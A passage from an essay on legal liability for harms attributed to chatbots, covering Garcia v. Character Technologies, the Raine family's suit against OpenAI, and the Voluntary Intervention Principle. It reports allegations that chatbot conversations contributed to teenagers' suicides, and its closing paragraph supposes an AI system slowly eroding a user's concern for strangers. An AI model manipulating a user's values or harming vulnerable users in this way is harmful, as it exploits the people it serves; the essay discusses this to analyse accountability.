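In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, the decision meant only that Sewell's own act did not defeat the case at the outset. In January 2026 the company and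 Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether his act broke the chain of responsibility.

OpenAI has more openly cited the user's conduct in its defense. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied in November that he had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The repeated advice is relevant to whether the company took care. The misuse argument is weaker, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public can foresee that some distressed teenagers will use it in ways the terms forbid.

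The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, a commentary from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a growing number of lawsuits over deaths and other harms that chatbots allegedly caused. Even if more families win, their cases may do little to weaken the Voluntary Intervention Principle, because a teenager in crisis, like Conrad Roy in *Commonwealth v. Carter*, is a doubtful example of someone acting freely, deliberately and with full information.

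A healthy adult whose concern for strangers had faded over years of conversation with an AI system would find it harder to bring a case. She could produce every message but might find no single reply after which she clearly cared less. She might also see no reason to sue, since by her new values she would have lost nothing.
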